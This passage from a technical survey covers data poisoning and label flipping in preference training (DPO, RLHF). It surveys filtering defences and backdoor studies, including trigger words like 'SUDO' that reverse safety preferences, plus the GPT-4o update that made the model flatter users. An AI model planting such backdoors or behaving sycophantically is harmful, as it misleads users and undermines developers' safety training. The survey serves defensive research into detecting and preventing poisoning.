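| DPO | 0.213 | – |
| DPO with penalty | 0.141 | – |
| Trim-K | 0.297 | 0.294 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.241 | 0.227 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.115 | 0.106 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.128 | 0.122 |

Trimming again made results worse on its own but improved them when combined with the penalty. The combination beat the penalty alone by 19%, twice the margin in the log-linear experiment, and recomputing the scores increased the margin to about 25%. With only 5% of labels flipped, every version with the penalty again did worse than ordinary DPO.

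It is unclear whether this would carry over to a model with billions of weights. Scoring a pair would require computing its gradient through the whole model instead of subtracting two short vectors, and this computation would have to be repeated whenever the scores were updated. Trim-K might also delete pairs mainly because their responses are long. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so long responses probably tend to have long gradients. The direction of a gradient contains information that its length doesn't, and filters such as Sever use it to look for groups of examples whose gradients point the same way.

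## Filtering training data by centroids and by gradients

Trim-K scores a pair by the harm a flip would do, so it deletes both flipped and unflipped pairs. Older research on data poisoning tried to identify the poisoned points. It mostly dealt with ordinary classifiers such as spam filters, where an attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data and the defender deletes suspicious ones before training. Some of these defences measure a point's distance from an average, and others examine its gradient.

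### Removing points far from a centroid

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies two filters for binary classification. Both use the centroids μ₊ and μ₋, the average feature vectors of the positive and negative examples. The sphere defence deletes any point too far from the centroid of its own class. The slab defence measures distance only along the line between the centroids, so it deletes a positive point x if |(x − μ₊)·(μ₊ − μ₋)| is too large.

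If the positive centroid is (2, 0) and the negative centroid is (−2, 0), a positive point at (2, 5) is 5 away from the positive centroid but has a slab score of 0. A negative point at (−2, 0) mislabelled as positive is only 4 away from the positive centroid, but its slab score is 16.

For preference pairs, we can treat each difference vector d as a positive example and −d as a negative one, which gives the centroids μ and −μ. A flip then moves a typical pair by about twice the length of μ along the slab. This shift is detectable only if it is large compared with how much uncorrupted pairs vary in the same direction. In the PRISM dataset, the mean difference predicted 59% of choices, which implies a standard deviation of more than four times the length of μ. A flip there would move a typical pair by less than half a standard deviation, which is far too little to detect.

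Steinhardt and colleagues wanted a limit on the damage from any attack, including ones nobody had thought of. Their argument uses the fact that the loss is never negative, so a model's loss on the clean data can't exceed its total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. For any fixed weights, that total is at most

(average loss on clean data) + (poisoned share) × (largest loss of any point that passes the filter).

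Training minimizes the total loss, so the trained model's total can't exceed this value, whichever weights are used to compute it. The researchers therefore searched for the weights that make it smallest. The certificate is approximate because it assumes that training and test losses are similar and that the filter removes little important clean data.

In the first experiments, the defender knew the true centroids, which a real defender wouldn't. The datasets were images of the digits 1 and 7 and photographs of dogs and fish, with added poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data. The certified limits on test error were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs, and no attack tried caused more than 4%. Adding copies of clean points with the wrong label was one of the weaker attacks.

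The same filters worked much less well on text. For a classifier that sorted IMDb reviews into positive and negative, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. Each review was a vector with 89,527 entries, one per word, and most words have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. Unpoisoned reviews vary widely in those words, so the sphere has to be large, while the centroids are close together. This gives an attacker plenty of room to add poisoned reviews that the filter won't remove. General preference data probably resembles the reviews more than the digits, since its pairs differ in topic, length and style as well as quality.

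### When the poison moves the filter

In practice, a defender has to estimate the centroids from data that may already contain poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues did this, the error with 30% poison rose from about 1% on both image datasets to 40% for the digits and 22% for the photographs. If two classes are equally large and all the poison goes into one of them, it makes up 0.3/(0.5 + 0.3) = 37.5% of that class. It can then move the class's centroid more than a third of the way towards the poison, which also rotates the slab. With 5% poison or less, both datasets were still safe.

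Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed that a small amount of poison is enough for text. They tested five filters, which deleted points that

- were far from their class centroid,
- were far from it along the line between centroids,
- had a high loss under a model trained on all the data,
- lay outside the main principal directions, or
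- were far from their nearest neighbours.

Attacks that added 3% poisoned data got past these filters and raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDb. Earlier attacks, designed without filters in mind, all failed. A filter that stops known attacks may therefore do little against an attacker who knows about it.

These filters share a weakness, which is that they judge each point against statistics computed partly from the poisoned points. If an attacker coordinates the poisoned points, each of them can look normal, and the trained model may even fit them well. Koh and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty on large weights can make a model more vulnerable, because the model becomes less able to fit a few poisoned points without changing its other answers. This complicates the case for the penalty, which gave most of the protection in Yang and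 colleagues' experiments with flipped labels.

### How Sever works

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, use the same kind of filter as robust mean estimators but apply it to per-example gradients, so their method belongs to both families. It works as follows:

1. Train the model normally on all the remaining data.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at the trained weights.
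3. Subtract the average gradient from each one.
4. Find the top singular vector v of the centred gradients, the direction in which they vary most.
5. Score each example by the square of its centred gradient's projection onto v.
6. Delete the examples with the highest scores and return to step 1.

The theoretical version of the algorithm chooses the cutoff at random and stops when the scores are small enough. In the experiments, the researchers instead deleted a fixed share of the data in each of a few rounds.

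Sever's guarantee assumes that the honest gradients have a standard deviation of at most s in every direction. If an adversary replaces a share η of the data, Sever very probably finds weights where the size of the true loss's gradient is at most a constant times s√η, plus any error from imperfect training. This limit doesn't grow with the number of weights. But the guarantee only holds if the number of examples is at least roughly proportional to the number of weights, which rules out most language model training. For the logistic loss, the excess loss is only guaranteed to shrink as the fourth root of η.

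On the Enron data, the researchers tried 96 variants of an attack developed by Koh and colleagues. With 1% poison, Sever's error never exceeded 7.34%, while the worst errors of the other filters ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. A model trained on clean data had an error of 3%. On a drug-design dataset with 10% poison, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, while the other methods' errors ranged from 1.51 to 2.33. Training on clean data gave an error of 1.23. Many of the simpler filters did worse than no filter because they mainly deleted good points, as Trim-K did against targeted flips.

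With 3% poison in the Enron data, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. Some poisoned emails had no gradient after the first round of training because the model already fitted them, so Sever could detect them only after deleting others. A third round of deletion reduced the error to at most 7.4%. An attack designed around Sever's scores might still do better than these did.

### What centring adds

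Suppose every correctly labelled pair has a gradient of +1, every flipped pair has −1, and 20% of labels are flipped. The mean gradient is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Subtracting it leaves 0.4 for a correct pair and −1.6 for a flipped pair, and squaring these values gives scores of 0.16 and 2.56. Without centring, both pairs score 1, because squaring removes the sign. Flips leave the principal directions in ProFS unchanged for the same reason.

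At a flip rate of ε, the centred scores are 4ε² for correct pairs and 4(1 − ε)² for flipped ones. The gap is 4(1 − 2ε), which falls to zero at 50%, where the mean is also zero. Above 50%, correct pairs score higher and the filter deletes them first. In the earlier example, where an adversary flipped 100 of 150 labels about medical advice, the correct labels would score four times as high as the wrong ones if all 150 pairs shared one direction.

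Sever computes gradients after training, when their average is already close to zero, so centring makes little difference. In DPO, the per-example weights separate the correct pairs from the flipped ones instead. Of the five pairs that share one direction, one has a flipped label. Before training, every weight is 0.5 and the mean gradient is 0.3, so the centred scores are 0.04 for the correct pairs and 0.64 for the flipped one. After training, the correct pairs have a weight of 0.2 and the flipped one has 0.8. The mean is now zero, but the scores are the same because a flip always changes a pair's gradient by the same amount.

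The gap closes if the model memorizes the flipped labels, because every pair's gradient then shrinks towards zero. A defender would therefore need to compute the scores before that happens.

Training matters more when pairs differ in length. In the earlier 100-pair example, 20 pairs have a projection of 3 and 80 have a projection of 0.5. An attacker who expects Trim-K flips 20 of the short pairs. The table gives the scores for a DPO model with a single weight and β = 1.

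| Pairs | Trim-K score | Centred gradient score, before training | Centred gradient score, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 long, correct | 3 | 1.21 | 0.00002 |
| 60 short, correct | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| 20 short, flipped | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.141 |

Before training, the long honest pairs have the highest scores, so deleting the top 20 would remove honest pairs, as Trim-K does, and leave a mean projection of 0.25. After training, the model fits the long pairs so well that they have almost no gradient, and the flipped pairs have the 20 highest scores. Deleting those 20 leaves a mean projection of 1.125.

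Real gradients vary in many directions, and the top singular vector may reflect a harmless difference, such as topic or length. Sever would then delete honest pairs that are extreme in that respect. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often has a few directions with large variation even without poison.

### Filtering preference pairs by their gradients

No published work appears to test Sever itself on preference pairs, but results for other filters give some reason for caution. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) reports that common defences against label flips have "only limited efficacy" on preference data. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* proposes jointly choosing the reward model's weights and the share 1 − ε of pairs that those weights fit best. Much like the cleaning step in Hölder-DPO, this discards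 labels to which the model assigns low probability, so if most labels on one subject are wrong, they could remain in the data.

*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynamic Trajectory Valuation (DTV), which is probably the method most similar to Sever that has been tested on preference pairs. At every training step, DTV computes each pair's gradient and takes its inner product with the average gradient of the batch. It leaves a pair out of that step if the inner product is negative, because the pair would push the model against the batch as a whole. For example, if correctly labelled pairs have a gradient of +1, flipped pairs have a gradient of −1, and 20% of pairs are flipped, the average gradient is 0.6. The inner products are then 0.6 for the correct pairs and −0.6 for the flipped ones, so DTV drops exactly the flipped pairs.

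DTV can keep a flipped pair with a very large gradient, because that gradient is part of the average used to judge it. If nine correct pairs have a gradient of 1 and one flipped pair has −10, the average is −0.1, so DTV keeps the flipped pair and drops the nine correct ones. A variant called DTV-Loo compares each pair with the average of the others. It would drop the flipped pair, but also the correct ones, since the average of the others is still negative for each of them. Capping the length of the gradients would solve the problem in this example.

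Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback after corrupting some pairs by mismatching responses and flipping labels. The table shows how often the final model ranked clean test pairs correctly, averaged over five runs. The margin filter removes 10% of pairs according to their DPO margins.

| Corrupted pairs | DPO | Margin filter | DTV | DTV-Loo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
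| 20% | 50.1% | 54.4% | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 48.6% | 44.1% | 52.0% |

DTV-Loo performed best at every corruption level, but the simple margin filter achieved most of the same improvement. The difference in their final accuracy was statistically significant only at 40% corruption.

These accuracies are low. Luo and colleagues reached about 65% with the same model and dataset, so Jia and colleagues' training settings may have been poor, which would make it easier for any filter to help. The 43.0% for ordinary DPO is worse than guessing. Randomly flipping 40% of the labels shouldn't cause that, so the model may have learned a consistent error from the mismatched responses.

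A batch average also contains little information about narrow subjects. In the medical example, a batch of 64 contains about one of the 150 pairs on average. DTV would mostly compare that pair with pairs on other subjects, so its decision would be weak evidence of whether the medical label is right.

### Influence functions and trusted pairs

One way to stop an attacker from moving the reference point is to take it from trusted data. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how giving a pair slightly more weight in training would change a reward model's loss on a small validation set. For pair i, the estimate is

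−∇L · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ,

where ∇L is the gradient of the validation loss, ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the pair's own loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that the pair makes the model worse on the trusted data.

In one test, 6.56% of the labels in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF were flipped to favour longer answers. In a separate test, 4.17% were flipped to favour answers that flatter or agree with the user. Detection was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Influence functions had an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery. Other scoring methods had about 0.6, including distance from the validation examples, which uses a similar idea to a sphere defence. GPT-4o found fewer of the flipped pairs than influence functions did at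 the same rate of false alarms.

To find the length bias, the researchers used a validation set in which the better answers were short. When they used a validation set from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC fell to 0.62. The method can therefore check for a suspected bias, but it might miss one that nobody has thought of. However, 50 well-chosen validation pairs were enough, and a company could check that many very carefully.

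The researchers also looked for mistakes in the original HH-RLHF labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. Deleting all 100 suspicious pairs would also have discarded 38 labels that the reviewers considered correct. They judged the other 15 pairs to be ties. The 13% of random pairs judged mislabelled is lower than the usual estimate of 25% for this dataset, though with only 100 pairs the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%.

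Min and colleagues' method may also make it practical to try Sever on language models. Each gradient had 42 million entries, even though training adjusted only small added matrices, and storing the gradients for 100,000 pairs would take 16 terabytes. Compressing each gradient to about 65,000 entries reduces this to about 26 gigabytes and approximately preserves the inner products between gradients. Sever can compute its scores from these inner products alone. Compressing 100,000 gradients took 11 hours, and Sever would have to repeat the compression and the training in every round.

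### Cleaning with outside judges

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 methods of cleaning preference data in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. None of the methods used centroids or per-example gradients. Most used language models or reward models to judge the labels, and the rest used rules such as preferring complex prompts. Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

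The most successful method deleted a pair if more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected response above the chosen one. The table compares this with flipping the labels of those same pairs, and with deleting the pairs that scored worst under reward models trained on the suspect dataset itself, as Wang and colleagues did. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Delete by outside vote | Flip by outside vote | Delete by models trained on the dataset |
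|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.33 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 3.89 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 6.53 |

Deleting the pairs flagged by an outside vote gave the highest score of any method on all four datasets. Flipping their labels helped on HH-RLHF, as it did in *RLTHF*, but hurt results on the other three. Many of the flagged pairs in HelpSteer2 had vague prompts and two poor answers, so reversing the label couldn't make them useful.

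Cleaning also helped more than a robust loss. Without cleaning, rDPO scored lower than ordinary DPO on every dataset. Deleting examples by outside vote improved rDPO on all four datasets, but it still scored lower than DPO trained on the uncleaned data.

An attacker who corrupts one dataset can't easily influence outside judges. But the reward model that scored the answers may share the voters' preferences, in which case it would rate models trained on the cleaned data higher than people would. Nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so the benchmark can't show how many errors each method caught or how many honest minority opinions it deleted. Yeh and Li propose building a dataset with partly verified labels to measure this directly.

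## What a few malicious annotators or users can do

Outside judges can catch a label that looks wrong, but a company also needs to know how much damage one dishonest worker or user could do undetected. Researchers have mostly studied this damage with backdoors, which ordinary tests miss because the tests don't include the trigger.

### The first backdoor studies

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, assumed that the same worker writes a prompt and ranks the two replies, as when Anthropic collected HH-RLHF. Their attacker asks for something harmful, ends the prompt with the word "SUDO" and marks the more harmful reply as better. They simulated this on about 42,500 pairs from the harmlessness data by adding "SUDO" to some prompts and flipping their labels.

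The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 reward model then scored the safer reply higher.

| Poisoned pairs | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A complete reversal of the model's preferences would give an accuracy of about 27%, so the backdoor was nearly perfect when 5% of the pairs were poisoned. With only 0.5% poisoned, or 212 pairs, the reward model already did worse than guessing when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts never fell.

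The language model itself was harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes highly scored responses more likely. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models generally responded to the trigger only when about 5% of the pairs contained it, though 3% was enough if PPO ran for two epochs or if all the poisoned prompts concerned a single topic, murder. The attacker no longer chooses or labels the responses during PPO, which probably explains some of this resistance. The attack also required the developer to reuse the poisoned prompts during PPO.

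DPO has no separate reward model to protect the language model from corrupted labels. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, tried the same attack on the same data with DPO, using 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. When they chose pairs at random, they had to poison about as much of the data as with PPO, 4 to 5%. They also tried training a model on clean labels first, then poisoning the pairs with the largest margins, where flipping a label has the largest effect on a trained model.

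GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's triggered answers from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned pairs | Random, 2 epochs | Chosen, 2 epochs | Random, 5 epochs | Chosen, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that corrupting 0.5% of the preference pairs is enough to backdoor a model trained with DPO. For Llama 2, this took several epochs of training, and two epochs had almost no effect. The attacker also needs a copy of the model trained on clean data to choose which pairs to corrupt, and a different model may be a poor substitute. When each model was used to rank the pairs, the top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma had 22% in common, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

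The trigger lets the attack succeed with little corrupted data. Without a trigger, even well-chosen label flips had to cover about 25% of the data, far more than a single worker is likely to control.

The researchers also tested three filters on the poisoned data. One flagged extreme projections onto the top principal direction of the model's representations, one clustered the gradients, and one removed pairs with a high loss. All three missed most of the poison. Removing the 10% of pairs with the *lowest* loss did better, catching about 60% of the chosen poison, though not the random poison. A trigger can evidently make wrong labels easy to predict, which is a problem for methods that flag labels to which the model gives a low probability, such as the cleaning step in Hölder-DPO.

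### PoisonBench

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, each trained with DPO for one epoch. In the first attack, a language model rewrote preferred replies to mention a name such as Tesla or Starbucks, and the prompt ended with the trigger "What do you think?" About 4,800 pairs, or 3% of HH-RLHF, were poisoned.

On average across four target words, the trigger raised the share of answers containing the target word by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models weren't consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 series, the increase was 31 points at 7 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion.

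The wording of the trigger mattered as much as the model. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, "What do you think?" raised the rate by 6 points and "SUDO" by 97. Triggers that don't fit the surrounding text tended to work better, so it may help to search the data for odd strings, but that wouldn't find every attack. *GREAT* (2025) studies backdoors that respond to a class of emotional wording, including triggers that never appeared in training.

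The second attack flipped labels on 5% of UltraFeedback and added the trigger to those prompts. After clean training, Llama-3.1-8B's helpfulness score from a reward model was 64. The poisoned model scored about 6 when the trigger was present.

Fu and colleagues also repeated the flipping attack on HH-RLHF with different losses. The trigger lowered Llama-2-7B's helpfulness by 37.2 points under DPO and 37.7 under rDPO. rDPO assumes that flips are random, but the attack flips every pair that contains the trigger. IPO had the smallest drop, 29.5 points, but it also changed the model's behaviour on prompts without the trigger more than DPO did.

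They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially, because the logarithm of a name's frequency rises in proportion to the poisoned share. But their formula suggests that very small shares have little effect. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, it gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poisoned data, 0.07% with 0.1%, 0.25% with 1% and 4.5% with 3%.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found that poisoning had a limited effect. In its DPO experiment, 10% of the HH-RLHF pairs taught models to prefer responses that criticized AI whenever the subject came up, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers the models wrote for new prompts. Teaching a model to rank a poisoned response higher is apparently easier than teaching it to write one.

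### Why a backdoor should fail against an average

A simple argument suggests that averages are much harder to backdoor. In it, each pair has two features. The first is how much safer the labelled winner is than the loser, and the second equals the first if the trigger is present and is 0 otherwise. An ordinary pair is then (1, 0), and a triggered pair is (1, 1) if its label is right and (−1, −1) if it is flipped.

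If a share p of the pairs are triggered and flipped and the rest are ordinary, the mean difference is (1 − 2p, −p). The correctly labelled pair (1, 1) then scores 1 − 3p. With 1% poison that score is 0.97, so the safe reply still ranks higher. The attacker would have to poison more than a third of the data to reverse the ranking.

A model trained on the same features can learn the weights (5, −10), which give every pair in the dataset a score of 5, including the flipped ones. With these weights, the backdoor works perfectly, however small p is. DPO starts in the direction of the mean difference and moves towards such weights only with further training. This fits the finding that extra epochs strengthen backdoors.

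A steering vector is even less suited to carrying a backdoor, because coordinated pairs like those in Anderson and colleagues' experiments change its direction for all prompts, whether or not they contain the trigger. The model's later layers might react differently when the trigger is present, but the averaging does nothing to cause that.

The argument is weaker against an unusual trigger, which might produce a very large feature. If the second feature is 10 instead of 1, the mean gives the correct triggered pair a score of 1 − 102p, so poisoning about 1% of the data is enough to reverse its sign. Capping the length of the difference vectors would help.

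Experiments have tested only the half of the argument about trained models. Fu and colleagues put a year in every prompt, using 2022 or 2023 for clean pairs and 2024 or 2025 for poisoned ones. Qwen-1.5-14B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the years 2020 to 2023 and between 17 and 20 for 2024 to 2027, so the model had learned a general condition that it applied even to years it had not seen in training. The half about mean differences remains untested, because none of these backdoor studies computed one from its poisoned pairs.

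### Whether the share or the number matters

The effect of poisoned pairs on an average depends only on their share of the dataset, so 250 bad pairs have a hundredth of the effect in a dataset a hundred times larger. When a model is trained on the data, the number of poisoned pairs often matters more than their share.

The largest study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents in the training data in which gibberish followed a trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, every model learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made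 up 0.00016% of the text in the largest model's training data.

The researchers found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. They didn't test preference training or whether a backdoor from pretraining persists through later training.

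Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, also studied supervised fine-tuning. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on those lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists from the ordinary model for other users to the training data, the trained copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect.

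Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. Suppose a poisoned example has a task feature of 3 and a trigger feature of 1, and the model must predict a trait of 1. The smallest weights that fit are (0.3, 0.1), so 90% of the prediction comes from the task feature. An unrelated question that contains the trigger has features (0, 1), and the model predicts only 0.1 for it. Adding clean examples, which have features (3, 0) and a trait of 0, forces the weights to (0, 1) and raises the prediction for the same question to 1.

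A company could therefore train a test model on a suspicious batch of data, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor after mixing the batch with clean data. The clean examples had the strongest effect when they closely resembled the poisoned ones in task and format. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning datasets also contained such a contrast. In each dataset, half of the harmful requests had the trigger, and the other half lacked it and were followed by refusals. Ordinary preference data is also full of pairs without the trigger, though Clarke and colleagues didn't test preference training.

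There is less evidence from the preference stage. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share of poisoned pairs matters more than their number, because two epochs with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one epoch with 5%. This doesn't settle the question, because showing a model the same pairs twice isn't equivalent to adding new ones. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who can only add pairs may need a large number of them. Attacks may also be less effective at the preference stage than results from supervised fine-tuning suggest. When Fu and colleagues moved their content attack to supervised fine-tuning, its average success on Phi-2 rose from 4 to 86 points.

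### Planting claims with votes

Ordinary users have less control than hired annotators, because they can't write the model's replies. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that works despite this. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one, depending on the result. Whenever the false one appears, the attacker gives it a thumbs-up. In one example, the false statement is that a "wag" is an African animal that likes apples.

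A simulation of this attack used Zephyr-7B and 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them malicious. It mainly used KTO, a training method that needs only a good or bad rating for each response. In multiple-choice questions about invented things, the model went from choosing the false claim 5% of the time to 51%, or to 65% if the attacker had added the question itself to the coin-flip prompt. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%.

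They also varied the amounts of malicious and ordinary feedback separately, which better tests whether the share or the number of malicious examples matters. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Ordinary feedback is mostly about other subjects, so it does little to counteract malicious feedback that is consistent about one subject.

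The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. In datasets of up to 5,000 examples, invented facts and false news did not appear in these answers, even when 40% of the examples were malicious. With 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant, probably because the model could already write it. It appeared in 60% of solutions with the original 200 examples.

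Switching to DPO reduced the effect to 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in free answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the effect with KTO, but it is several times smaller. A real company might also notice hundreds of coin-flip prompts from one account.

### A bias that most users share

Feedback can also corrupt a model without any attacker. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

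OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings may therefore be only part of the cause. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

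No filter for unusual labels would have found this problem. If most users prefer the more flattering answer, flattery is part of the mean difference. The votes farthest from the mean then come from people who dislike flattery, so a filter would delete those first. Medians and losses that discount unlikely labels have the same weakness.

Testing the model on more users didn't help, because they had the same bias, and finding a shared bias takes a standard from outside the group that has it. In a small trial before the release, users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. It has since promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

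### Controls on who gives feedback

The simplest protection against a single attacker is a limit on how much feedback each person can give. About twenty workers supplied most of the early HH-RLHF data, and they averaged about 4% of it each, which is close to the share of poisoned data that was enough for an attack in the early backdoor studies. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than the share, the limit should be a fixed number of labels, because 1% of a very large dataset could still be thousands of labels. An attacker with many accounts could evade the limit, so the company would also need to check identities.

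Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the replies. An attacker who writes prompts could still insert a trigger but couldn't choose its label. This could help a lot, because Pathmanathan and colleagues found that label flips without a trigger had to cover 25% of the data to work.

Repeated labels work in a similar way. Suppose an attacker and two honest people label a triggered pair, and the majority decides. If honest people are wrong 25% of the time, the attacker wins whenever either of them errs, which happens in 1 − 0.75² ≈ 44% of cases. Most triggered pairs would then have the right label, so the trigger would no longer predict the wrong answer. With four honest labellers, the attacker wins in only 26% of cases, but every extra label costs money.

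Relabelling doesn't help if the poison is in the text and the label is reasonable. In *PoisonBench*, a reward model gave the poisoned replies, which mentioned Tesla, an average score of 59.5, compared with 60.6 for the original preferred replies and 55.3 for the rejected ones. An honest annotator would therefore often choose the poisoned reply over the rejected one.

A company can also combine feedback by person instead of by pair. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider labellers who misreport their preferences to pull the model towards their own taste. They prove that under an existing method, one such labeller can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody else cares about.

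Their alternative fits a separate linear reward model to each person's labels and takes the median of each weight across people, so one person's extreme estimate has little effect. It then allows for uncertainty by choosing the behaviour that does best under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data.

A median across people should also resist backdoors, though Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't study them. If only the attacker's prompts contain the trigger, everyone else's estimate of the trigger's weight stays near zero, and so does the median.

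Guarantees against misreporting can lead to worse outcomes or require a great deal of data. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, and the researchers prove that with k labellers, any fully strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible outcome. The median method is only approximately strategyproof and needs an extra assumption about which behaviours the model can produce. With d features and n labels per person, its error is of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), leaving out constants and a factor for how well the labels cover the relevant behaviour. For 10 features and 100 people, the first term is 0.32, and making the second equally small takes a million labels from each person. Simpler versions may work with far less data, but the theorem doesn't show that.

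Min and colleagues' tests on labels that favoured flattery suggest that a small set of carefully checked pairs can reveal shared biases. Such a set is less useful against backdoors, because it would look normal if it didn't contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr's reward model stayed accurate on clean pairs even when 10% of the data was poisoned. *SAFER* (2025) proposes using interpretable features inside a reward model to find the annotations that most affect safety, which could help auditors decide which pairs to read.

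Many of these controls depend on records of who wrote each prompt and who supplied each label. Fu and colleagues note that model owners usually don't have the full history of their preference data. Such records also help after an attack. Fu and colleagues retrained a backdoored Qwen-1.5-14B to treat the poisoned replies as rejected, and the number of its 8,552 test answers that mentioned Tesla fell from 5,546 to zero. This repair requires knowing which pairs were poisoned. A company that has found one poisoned pair can use its records to find everything else the same person submitted.
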